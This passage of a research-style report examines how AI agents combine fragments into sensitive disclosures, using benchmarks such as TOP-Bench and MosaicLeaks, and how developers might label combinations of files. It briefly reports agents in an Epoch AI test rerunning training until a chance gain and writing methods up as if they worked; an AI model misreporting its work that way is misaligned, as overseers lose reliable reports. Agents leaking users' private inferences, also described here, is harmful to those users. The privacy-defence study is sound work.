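*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI agents disclose conclusions that they could reach only by combining sources. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report, which will go to the user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then mentions in the report that the user may be looking for another job, although nobody attacked the assistant or asked it about the user's career plans.

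Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, contains 1,000 invented cases of this kind. In each case, some combination of tool results supports a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. The agent reads a request and the descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, and receives a stored result from each tool it chooses. The task requires between two and five of the results, and each of these also contains one fragment of the secret. The task never requires the agent to state the secret, but the agent can't complete the task without collecting a revealing set.

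The six models that Qiao and colleagues tested completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6 per cent. Leakage rose from 78.7 per cent when the secret was split between two results to 93.4 per cent when it was split between five. Splitting the secret into more pieces did not protect it, because an agent that has to reconcile five sources for its task is already taking most of the steps needed to combine them.

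Three prompts with instructions to protect privacy made little difference, reducing average leakage from 89.4 per cent to between 86.7 and 88.0 per cent in the four models that received them. The same models leaked less when they could reason at length before answering, but still leaked in 81.4 per cent of cases, or 69.8 per cent with the most effective prompt. In 11 per cent of cases, the secret appeared in the written reasoning but not in the answer, so a company that stores its agents' reasoning may be creating another low-tier system that contains sensitive conclusions. Training one small model further, on examples of safe answers and comparisons between good and bad ones, reduced its leakage from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent on a separate set of 500 cases.

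These figures don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Qiao and colleagues built every case to make a leak possible. Some of the combinations are very easy. In one published case, the first tool result contains a coded marker and the second contains a legend that explains it. The secret is that someone's network records contain packet addressing signals, and the first result already includes the hint "packet endpoint route marker". A language model judged that the first result wasn't enough to support the secret, but a network engineer might disagree. The high leakage rates are therefore better evidence that agents repeat what they have put together than that they are good at difficult inferences.

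### MosaicLeaks and revealing web searches

An agent can also disclose fragments to outsiders while it is working. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies research agents that read a company's private documents and search the public web during the same task. The search engine's operator sees each query, and anyone who runs an intervening proxy server or browser extension may see it too. These observers don't see the private documents, but they may be able to infer their contents from the queries.

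The benchmark consists of 1,001 chains of questions, in which the agent usually needs one answer to find the next. The private documents describe a fictional grocer, health care provider and car maker, and the web pages come from a fixed collection. Of the chains, 790 combine private and public documents, 207 use only private documents and four use only the web. The researchers discarded generated questions that a model could search for without mentioning the linking detail from an earlier document. The remaining tasks are therefore unusually likely to lead an agent to leak private information.

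The paper's main example involves a grocer, Lee's Market. The agent searches the web twice for the company's traffic growth in 2020, then finds the answer, 15 per cent, in a private document. The next question depends on that number, such as in which year Instagram's share of some content was 15 per cent. The agent's third query therefore contains "15%" but not the company's name. The third query alone reveals nothing about Lee's Market, and the first two reveal only what the agent was looking for, but an observer who sees all three in order can guess that the company's traffic grew by 15 per cent. This is an abductive channel, since the observer has to assume that the agent used the answer to one question in the next.

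To measure leakage, Gurung and colleagues gave a second language model the full list of web queries in order and asked it to act as the adversary. They tested it at three levels:

- **Intent:** the adversary works out which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answers:** the adversary is given specific questions about the private documents and answers them correctly.
- **Full information:** the adversary makes true statements about the private documents without being given any questions.

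The headline leakage rate is the share of tasks in which the adversary got at least one private answer or statement wholly or partly right. It leaves out intent. It includes cases where a single query revealed something, so it doesn't measure the mosaic effect alone.

Gurung and colleagues tested a prompt that explained the risk and discouraged searches that reveal information. The table gives their results for six open models on 344 test tasks. A model succeeds at a task if it answers every question in the chain correctly.

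| Model | Leakage without the prompt | Leakage with the prompt | Success without the prompt | Success with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 25.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 27.2% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% | 17.9% | 15.2% | 25.6% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 9.7% | 1.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% |

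The prompt nearly eliminated leakage in Gemma and had no effect on StepFun. Where it helped, it seems to have worked mainly by making the agent search the web less often, rather than by making its queries reveal less.

Training worked better, but only when it penalized leakage. When the researchers rewarded the smallest Qwen model only for finding the right documents, its success rate rose from 48.7 to 59.3 per cent, but its leakage also rose, from 34.0 to 51.8 per cent. The model had learned to search more, which gave the adversary more information. When the researchers also penalized leakage, the success rate was 58.1 per cent and leakage fell to 6.5 per cent.

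The penalty is interesting because it scores a set of queries both separately and in combination. A small classifier, trained for the purpose, estimates the probability P that a list of queries leaks something private. Let w be the agent's latest batch of queries and W the recent queries including that batch. The two costs are

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

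and the penalty is the larger of the two. Suppose the latest batch scores 0.3 by itself, the earlier queries score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.8. The direct cost is zero, because the batch looks harmless alone. The mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent still pays for the query that completed the picture.

When Gurung and colleagues trained the model with only the direct cost, which judges batches one at a time, leakage fell by more than half, to 15.1 per cent. Penalising only the extra leakage from combining batches reduced it to 14.5 per cent. The model needed both costs to reach 6.5 per cent. Single-item review would miss more than this comparison suggests, because one batch can contain several queries that are revealing only together.

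The trained model searched the web more often than the original, 5.1 times per task instead of 3.8, but it named the company in 16.8 per cent of its queries instead of 42.9 per cent. Software achieved a large part of the same effect much more simply, by deleting from the original model's queries any names and figures it recognised from the private documents. This reduced leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

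These results have several limits. The adversary saw every query from a task, in order and unmixed with anyone else's, whereas a real observer might see only some of them. The companies' secrets were mostly business figures, which are easier to recognise in a query than a training method would be. The same model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, wrote the list of secrets, labelled the examples used to train the classifier, and acted as adversary and judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced it as adversary and judge on 100 tasks, measured leakage rose throughout, to 52.0 per cent for the original model and 14.3 per cent after privacy training. More generous judging may explain some of the increase, but a more capable adversary probably also extracts more from the same queries.

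In 75.7 per cent of the tasks, Opus could still identify what the privacy-trained agent was researching. This may be the most worrying result for an AI developer. If Dunmore's agent repeatedly searches for papers on one unusual way of ordering training data, an observer learns where the company's research is going without recovering any figures.

### Whether assembling a mosaic still takes an expert

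Quist told classifiers to imagine an expert reader. That assumption was somewhat reassuring, since few people have both the expertise to interpret a configuration file and the time to read 10,000 of them.

Language models weaken that protection in two ways. They supply background knowledge, so a contractor who has never heard of the factor of six can still estimate the flagship's size. They also make it cheap to read collections that nobody would have paid an engineer to go through. A thief no longer needs to know which files are important before copying them. Stolen files that were too disorganised to use at the time may become useful later, as long as the methods in them aren't outdated. Quist's distinction between a clerk's compilation and an expert's also becomes less helpful if one tool can produce either.

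But a model that can easily read every file in a collection may still miss some mosaics. A collection of 10,000 files contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, too many for even a machine to examine. The model needs a question to narrow the search, and it may still take an expert to think of a good one. Anyone might ask how large the flagship model is, but they are much less likely to ask whether the team changed its optimiser halfway through training unless they already suspect it.

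A model also can't supply a fact that none of the files contains, and it can combine facts that don't belong together. If it matches the anonymous run in Dunmore's log to the wrong model, it will calculate a precise but wrong parameter count. TOP-Bench and MosaicLeaks both test secrets that a model could recover from a handful of sources, which is easier than reconstructing a training recipe.

Unlike an outsider, an insider who gets a doubtful answer can ask the assistant to look for a second source or ask a colleague in the right chat channel. Combining Dunmore's fragments has always required both expertise and access to the files, and as expertise becomes easier to get, more depends on who has access.

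## How much assembled fragments help a rival

If someone with access assembles Dunmore's fragments and passes the result to a rival, the rival still has to use it to train a better model. How much easier the fragments make that depends on what the rival can learn from them.

A rival may know that a method works, know the idea behind it, know the settings it needs, or have the means to run it, and may have any of these without the others. The outsiders who tried to reconstruct o1 knew that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, but not how OpenAI did it. At Dunmore, the published abstract (fragment F) reveals the idea of the optimiser. If the experiment list (fragment E) uses the same name for it, the rival also learns that Dunmore thought the optimiser worth repeated attempts on its flagship, evidence it would otherwise need expensive runs of its own to get. Neither fragment gives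 the settings, such as the learning rate at which training stays stable, and no fragment provides the means to run the method, such as 20,000 chips.

### Rebuilding known improvements from hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI agents gain from descriptions of a method. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three and published the code for every record.

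In the benchmark, an agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. It may get no hint, or it may get pseudocode (an outline of the change to the code), a description in ordinary English, a short paper about the change, or some combination of these. Its score is the share of the speed-up it recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

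If the old record was ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent that reaches nine minutes scores 50 per cent. An agent that makes training slower scores below zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on 19 records in 6,840 runs, using five methods of organising the agent's search. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent on average. The table shows the average over the five search methods when the agents had hints.

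| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | Pseudocode and description | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 23% |

All three hints together beat the best single hint for three of the four models, but only R1 gained much. On average, o3-mini did better with pseudocode alone than with all three hints, although its best result with all three, 46 per cent, was the highest in the study. R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that R1 attempted complicated changes it only partly understood and filled the code with bugs.

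These results provide little evidence about the mosaic effect, because the three hints all describe the same change. A second hint adds little to the first, whereas each of Dunmore's fragments contains something the others lack.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to a rival's situation. In it, o3-mini had all three hints for every task but had to build on its own previous attempt instead of starting from the contestants' code. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, about 20 per cent of the second (compared with 60 per cent when it started from the correct code), and none of the third. Someone who reconstructs a recipe from fragments has the same problem, because each reconstructed part has to work with the others, and mistakes accumulate.

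### Later speedruns

Those four models are now well out of date. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work for about two weeks on another version of the contest. It counts training steps instead of minutes, and contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990.

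Both agents could read other people's public submissions and relied on them heavily. When Prime Intellect required original ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Opus found one of the main components of its record only because a restart made it check the latest submissions. The GPT-5.5 agent tried one published trick and then took about 74 hours to try another, nearly identical one.

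Such help mattered less to a stronger model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test of 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The best human entry took 2,600 steps. After almost nine days on eight chips, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry. It had closed about 41 per cent after the first day. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 36 per cent.

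None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked all resembled published ones, and almost every model found them. The models differed mainly in how carefully they ran their experiments. A leaked list of the successful changes would therefore have saved Fable some days of work, but Fable could have found most of them without it.

Combinations of changes may be an exception. Late in its run, when no single change helped any more, Fable began testing pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. A researcher who tests one change at a time would discard both. A leaked configuration file with both switched on would reveal a pair that ordinary testing tends to miss.

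Some tricks from the speedrun help in real training, although Prime Intellect isn't confident that a contest this small would produce useful ones. Contestants invented an optimiser called Muon, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large models, later adopted.

### A method the agents had never seen

Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave two agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a technique for the stage after a model's main training run. Owen and Bye compared the results with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

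Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

The same model closed 82 per cent of the gap in one test and none of it in the other, with a broadly similar amount of chip time. In the speedrun, many small adjustments help, most of them variations on published work, and an agent finds out quickly whether each one worked. SDPO is a single specific idea, and the task gave no hint of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related argument that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it isn't. If this is right, a rival gains little from a leak of routine tuning and much more from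 a leak of an unusual idea.

Even access to the idea wasn't enough to match the original method. Two models released later, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of SDPO from their training data. Astra got the highest score in the test with a partial version, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

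Fable 5.1's failure shows why the kinds of knowledge are more useful together. When a leaked idea fails in a rival's first tests, the rival can't tell whether the idea is bad or the settings are wrong. A single line in an experiment list showing that Dunmore kept using the method would give the rival good reason to go on adjusting the settings, even though the line contains no technical detail.

A rival that used agents would also have to check their work. Both agents in the original test repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote up their methods as if the methods had worked. But any serious rival would also employ engineers who have trained large models before, so all these scores probably understate what it could do with the same hints.

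### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known test of what skilled people can do with public information is the Nth Country Experiment, which the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb without any secret information. Three took part, two at a time. When they wanted to do an experiment, they described it in detail, and the laboratory's staff told them what the result would have been. They produced a plutonium implosion design, the harder of the two basic types, and the laboratory's experts concluded that it would probably have worked.

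The physicists began with the most valuable fact, that such bombs work. They also did not have to make plutonium, which was the hardest part. In both respects they resemble a rival that knows what Dunmore has achieved but lacks the chips to repeat it.

The comparison is poor in other respects. The physicists could calculate much of what they needed from known laws, but no theory predicts which mixture of training data will work best, so engineers have to run tests. These tests are much easier to run and hide than nuclear tests, since a developer can try a training method on a small model in an afternoon without anyone noticing.

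The standard of success also differs, because any bomb that explodes is dangerous, even if its design is 20 years old, while a training recipe that was the best in the world two years ago may be worth very little to a competitor. A partial recipe can still help, since a model trained with half of Dunmore's improvements would be better than one trained with none.

The experiment is also evidence about what people can learn from public sources rather than leaks. It shows that keeping a design secret may protect it less than its owners think, if capable people can work it out in a few years anyway. This bears on whether AI developers have secrets worth stealing.

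### The dispute over algorithmic secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an insight can be worth more to a thief than a model. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but the model soon goes out of date, while a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who obtained the method before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have made each later model much more useful.

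They also accept that a recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these could still sell it to someone who has them, or use part of it to fix one weakness.

Buck gives a much lower estimate in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck estimates that the private information that comes with a job at a frontier developer is as useful as a crystal ball that sees about two and a half months ahead. The median view among the company staff Buck had asked was similar. Buck thinks developers have little "secret sauce", because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data.

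The essay does mention important secrets. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 quiet for about ten months. Buck says OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Buck wanted to know what would help an outsider make AI safer, and ranked algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose, but a competitor would rank them much higher. Buck also hears industry rumours and talks to researchers at the companies all the time, so two and a half months is an insider's lead over an unusually well-informed outsider.

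Still, it is possible to work out roughly what such a lead would be worth to a rival. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every eight months, as in the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, their effect is roughly that of tripling computing power every year. At that rate, a lead of m months is worth a factor of 3^(m/12):

| Lead in algorithms | Equivalent increase in computing power |
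|---|---|
| 2.5 months (Buck's estimate) | 1.3 times |
| 10 months (OpenAI's silence about o1) | 2.5 times |
| 24 months | 9 times |

A gain of 1.3 times is worth a lot to a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but it wouldn't turn a minor developer into a leading one. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese developers would need a lead of nearly two years in algorithms to make up that difference. These estimates assume smooth progress, but insights arrive irregularly, so most months' secrets are probably worth less than the average and a few are worth far more.

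Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer DeepSeek as evidence that good algorithms can make up for scarce hardware, because its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones at perhaps a tenth of the computing power and cost. They also point out that DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and that analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The case shows that algorithms matter, but not that stolen algorithms would have made up for scarce hardware at a company with weaker engineers.

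Developers behave as if their secrets matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". This is weak evidence that the information is valuable, because Anthropic has little to lose by redacting it and might lose a lot by disclosing it mistakenly. But METR adds that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered, so the concern extended to what a competitor could infer.

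### What the open-weight gap can and can't settle

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. This fits Buck's view, because rivals with less computing power ought to be much further behind if closed developers had accumulated years of important secrets.

Buck acknowledges that distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one large complication. Open-weight developers have probably done a good deal of it. Distillation lets them copy many of a closed model's abilities without learning how its owner produced them, so they may be considerably further behind in algorithms than in performance.

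The size of the gap also depends on the task. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The same model set no records in Prime Intellect's larger speedrun.

We would also expect a small gap if Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are right that insights are hard to contain. Rivals may keep up because there is little to learn, or because insights spread within months through staff, suppliers and gossip. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether developers that guard their methods more closely stay ahead for longer, but outsiders can't easily measure how well a company keeps its secrets.

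The history of o1 suggests that each side is right about a different kind of secret. OpenAI had a large advantage for ten months while few outsiders knew the approach worked. After OpenAI announced the model, DeepSeek needed only about four months to release a comparable one, without having OpenAI's settings. Buck is probably right that most of what an insider knows will soon be public or obsolete, but the occasional exception is worth far more to a rival and may take only a few words to reveal.

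Buck also expects insiders' advantage to grow if one company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its research. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release its models, so outsiders would see less of what it can do. Two months of private knowledge would also include more progress than it does now, and a fragment hardly worth stealing today could become worth protecting.

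## Tiering rules that count combinations

A developer that decides some combinations are worth hiding must then label its files accordingly. It could raise the label on every item involved, raise it on only one or two, or label only the collection. This table sets out five possible rules.

| Rule | What the reviewer starts with | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the whole | A group of items and the most sensitive fact they reveal together | Gives every item the label that the fact deserves |
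| Labelled collection | A folder, database or document that holds several items | Labels the container by what its contents reveal together, and leaves the items alone |
| Quantity threshold | A number, and a count of similar items | Raises the label when the count reaches the number |
| Protected association | Two facts whose connection is sensitive | Restricts whatever shows the connection, and leaves both facts alone |
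| Keystone items | A list of revealing sets, and the cost of restricting each item | Restricts the cheapest group of items that includes at least one from every set |

### Three revealing sets at Dunmore

Suppose that Dunmore's security team has found three revealing sets among its six fragments.

The set {A, B, C} contains the job log, the utilisation figure and the slide with the token count. Someone who has all three can work out that the flagship model has about 480 billion parameters.

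The combination {E, F} consists of the experiment list and the published abstract. If the name Juniper appears in both, together they show that Dunmore has tried its published optimiser on the flagship.

If the experiment list (E) also includes two entries called "flagship-mix-25" and "flagship-mix-75", {C, D, E} reveals how Dunmore divides the flagship's data curriculum. From the list alone, the numbers could be percentages of code in the training data. But the job posting (D) mentions a staged curriculum, which suggests that the mixture changes when training is 25 and 75 per cent complete. The slide (C) gives the total, 24 trillion tokens, so the three stages contain 6, 12 and 6 trillion.

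D and F are public, so Dunmore can't restrict them. It can move the other four to a higher tier, but then some employees will have to request access or work without the information. The team rates this burden on an arbitrary scale. It gives A a 5 because engineers read the job log every day to find out why runs crashed. It gives B a 2, C a 4 and E a 3.

### Giving every item the level of the whole

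If the parameter count should be labeled "highly restricted", this rule gives the same label to every item that helps reveal it. The reviewer doesn't have to work out which item matters most. Items A, B, C and E at Dunmore all move up, at a total cost of 14.

An item can belong to several groups, so a high label tends to spread. Suppose that only the optimiser deserves the top tier. E gets the top label because it belongs to {E, F}. But a group that contains a top-tier item is itself top-tier, so a reviewer who applies the rule again has to raise C, which shares a group with E, and then A and B, which share a group with C. In a company with thousands of connected files, a strict reviewer would find it hard to stop raising labels.

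The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Industry Data Classification Framework* (2026) is a voluntary scheme with six levels for labelling company data, from DSL-0 to DSL-5+. To save effort, a company may give new data the highest level it could need, then lower the level after a full risk assessment. The framework warns that this can lead to unnecessary protection, but it considers it a significant risk to label data too low.

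This shortcut suits a small firm that keeps everything on one well-protected system, because a higher label then changes little about how people work. But Dunmore's fragments are in several systems that hundreds of people use. Unless somebody later does the full assessment, the temporary labels will become permanent.

### Labelling the collection above its items

The reviewer can instead look for places where the items are already together. Suppose a manager puts all six fragments in a briefing folder. The reviewer applies the test from section 1.7(e), finds that the folder reveals the parameter count, and labels the folder highly restricted. The original log, slide and list stay labeled internal, so engineers can keep using them and the rule adds almost no burden.

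The rule also protects very little against a patient insider, because an employee who can't open the folder can still read the job log one day and the slide another. It helps when a thief would get the folder but not the originals, for example by stealing a manager's laptop.

The US compilation rule is of this kind. The Department of Defense's 2025 manual also applies it to information already classified, so combining items at one level may raise them to a higher one. Officials must review their classification guides every five years, or sooner if a programme changes significantly. An AI developer would need to review its guides much more often, since it may train several models in five years. *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training document from the department, also warns staff that aggregating unclassified data may make it more sensitive, or even classified.

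The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) comes closer to a working procedure. It requires a review whenever an office joins two sets of data or builds a new system, and the office that is combining the data leads the review. There are six steps:

1. List the data, the risks and the people with an interest in the data, and tell the official who classifies such information that the guide may need a change.
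2. Rank the risks, and check whether the intended use is an authorised one.
3. Decide how sensitive the combined data are and what protection they need.
4. Check the plans against that protection, and write a data protection agreement.
5. Put the protection into effect.
6. Monitor it and reassess it every year, returning to step 1 if it isn't working.

The best feature of this procedure is that the review happens just before two databases are joined, when the person joining them knows exactly which items will be combined. Someone labeling a single file would have to imagine every possible combination. Dunmore could require a similar review before anyone builds a dashboard that joins the job log to the experiment list.

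However, the owner of an existing system can take a large shortcut and comply by certifying each year that the system has a current authorisation, that its risk review covered the aims of the six steps, and that controls are in place. This could involve a careful review or just a signature. The procedure also covers only combinations that an office plans to make, so it wouldn't apply to a contractor who asks an AI assistant how large the flagship is.

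The Australian Department of Home Affairs gives similar advice about containers, such as zip files. An unencrypted container normally takes the highest label of anything inside it, but may take a higher one if the collection is more valuable than the separate files. By default, new data that a recipient makes from labelled data also take the highest label of the originals. This is sensible for a copied table but not for a deduction. If someone calculated Dunmore's parameter count from two internal files, the answer would be labelled internal by default. The recipient may choose a higher label, but would first have to notice that the answer is more sensitive than the files.

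*Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft from the US standards agency NIST, helps agencies rate types of information, and the whole computer systems that hold them, as low, moderate or high impact. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a related NIST control, says agencies may focus on aggregation when they protect their most valuable systems. It suggests dividing high-impact systems into three bands to set priorities. This approach is closest to labelling the collection, where the collection is everything held on one computer system.

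Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Direction on the Security Categorization of Personal Information in the Aggregate* (2023), personal information that the government uses to deliver services should be labelled no higher than Protected B, however much of it an agency gathers in one place. Protected B covers information whose disclosure could cause serious injury outside the national interest. The direction acknowledges that large collections attract attackers and may need stronger safeguards, and it suggests storing old archives separately or offline. Unlike under any of the five rules, the amount of information affects how the system is protected but not the label.

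Dunmore could copy this by keeping its briefing folder labeled internal and monitoring it more closely. But if two folders labeled internal need different treatment, employees have to learn the difference from something other than the label.

### Setting a quantity threshold

Once someone has chosen the number for a threshold, software can apply it without further judgement. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist tried to derive such a number from the harm that each level represents. If losing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, one Secret item 100, and one Top Secret item 10,000, then losing 100 different Confidential items does as much damage as losing one Secret item, so a collection of 100 should be Secret. For the same reason, a collection of 100 different Secret items should be Top Secret.

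Quist thought this was sound in theory but might be unworkable. In one example, one report contains 60 Confidential items and another contains 50. Each report is Confidential because it has fewer than 100 items, but someone with both has 110, which together count as Secret. At the Department of Energy, an employee with an L clearance could see Confidential nuclear information but not Secret. Such an employee could properly obtain both reports and then have information they weren't cleared for. Quist asked whether the security office should then request a higher clearance for the employee or penalise whoever provided the second report.

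The total of 110 also assumes that the reports share no items. If 11 items appear in both, the employee has only 99 different items and the pair is still Confidential. Somebody would have to compare the reports line by line to find the overlap, and do the same for every other report the employee had read.

The scale works poorly at Dunmore. If an internal item counts as 1 and a public item as 0, the six fragments total 4, far below the threshold of 100, even though A and C alone reveal the approximate parameter count. A hundred unrelated error messages would reach the threshold and reveal nothing of interest. Adding up damage makes sense when the items are similar and each does its harm independently, as with a hundred passwords to a hundred different systems, but not when the harm comes from combining one item's figure with another's in a calculation.

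Quist also used the scale to support his claim that items that are harmless separately must be harmless together, since any number of zeros adds up to zero. But he conceded in a footnote that if officials balance the risks of release against the benefits, the risks may add up while the benefits overlap. Suppose ten files would each do 1 unit of harm if they leaked, and leaving any one of them open saves staff 2 units of work. A reviewer who considers each file separately would leave all ten open. If staff need only one of the ten, the company is accepting 10 units of harm to save 2 units of work.

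This concession is especially relevant to companies. Dunmore labels a log "internal" because the likely harm, though not zero, is small compared with the inconvenience of hiding it.

In a hypothetical that E. Smith discussed in 1982, the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is classified. Quist asks whether lists of 23, 498 or 499 should be classified too. If only the full list is classified, anyone can make it unclassified by deleting one location. Lowering the threshold to 400 doesn't help, because deleting one location from a list of 400 would also make it unclassified.

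As with the Army's five-record threshold, the right number depends on what the list would reveal. A saboteur needs the location of only one silo. If an enemy wants to destroy every silo at once, it needs nearly all the locations, and 499 are almost as useful as 500. If the builders arranged the silos in a regular pattern, 23 locations might be enough to work out where the others are.

The same count can also have very different consequences for different organizations. The Australian Department of Home Affairs compares two companies that each lose 100 customer records. A small firm with 100 customers would lose the records of its whole customer base, and its core services would probably stop. A corporation with a million customers would lose 0.01 per cent of its records, and normal work may continue. A percentage threshold would handle this case better, but the reviewer would need to know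 the total, which nobody knows for chat messages about a training run.

### Protecting only the association

At Dunmore, the experiment list and the abstract are sensitive together because the word "Juniper" links them. Dunmore could replace the descriptive names in the list with numbers and keep the table that matches numbers to methods in a highly restricted file. The list could then stay internal. Readers could no longer connect it with the abstract, and "flagship-mix-25" would disappear too, so the change breaks both {E, F} and {C, D, E}. Researchers would have to look up each number, but that may be less of a nuisance than losing access to the list.

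The UK Government's *Considerations for Security Advisors*, guidance for officials who advise on classification, comes closest to this rule. It distinguishes aggregation by volume from aggregation through links between data. Under the guidance, combining data doesn't usually change the classification of the components, but new information formed through a link may need a higher level. The whole dataset usually isn't raised to that level, so that staff can still share each part at its own level.

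Where volume itself creates a risk, the UK Government prefers adding markings or stronger technical controls over raising the classification. It also suggests processing sensitive subsets on a system approved for a higher classification. Dunmore's researchers could do this by matching run numbers to methods on a restricted machine and taking away only the results they need.

The US system can also protect associations. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the guide must list each version of an item separately if the item's level depends on what appears with it. At Dunmore, one entry might read "name of an optimiser: internal" and another "name of an optimiser with the model that uses it: highly restricted". The manual also describes a statement for each classified entry on how staff can refer to the subject without revealing the classified part. Dunmore could tell employees to write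 "the new optimiser" in chat instead of its name.

Similarly, under the Australian framework, a strongly encrypted file may have a lower label than its contents if the owner protects the key at the level of the contents and stores it separately. Someone can then carry the file on an ordinary USB stick.

But hiding links doesn't prevent the disclosure from {A, B, C}. The only link among those items is that the run in the log trained the flagship model, and a rival will guess that anyway. The rival can then calculate the rest using a formula that Dunmore can't classify. To prevent this disclosure, Dunmore has to hide one of the figures.

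### Protecting keystone items

The keystone principle requires at least one piece of a secret to stay protected. With several secrets, one piece may belong to more than one revealing set, so a developer can save effort by choosing which pieces to protect for all the secrets at once.

Mathematicians call this a minimum-cost hitting set problem. Let S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ be the revealing sets, and let c(i) be the cost of protecting item i. The task is to find a group of items H such that

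H contains at least one item from every set S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ

and the sum of c(i) over the items in H is as small as possible.

The security team first removes the public items, because it can't protect them. {E, F} becomes {E}, so Dunmore must protect E. {C, D, E} becomes {C, E}, which protecting E already covers. The team then needs to protect one item from {A, B, C}, and B is the cheapest.

| Items protected | Covers {A, B, C} | Covers {E, F} | Covers {C, D, E} | Cost |
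|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| B and E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| C and E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| A and E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |

Protecting B and E breaks every set at the lowest total cost, 5. Protecting only C would have a lower cost and break two of the sets, but anyone could still combine the experiment list with the abstract.

However, a rival can guess the utilisation figure in B, so {A, B, C} effectively becomes {A, C}, and restricting B would only make the rival's estimate less precise. The team now has to restrict either A, at 5, or C, at 4, so the best option is to restrict C and E, for a total of 7.

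Two of the six items therefore need a higher tier. Restricting only these two, instead of all four internal items, lets engineers keep reading the job log. A reviewer who looks at files separately may be surprised that a slide Dunmore has shown to its whole staff gets a higher label than a detailed log of its largest run.

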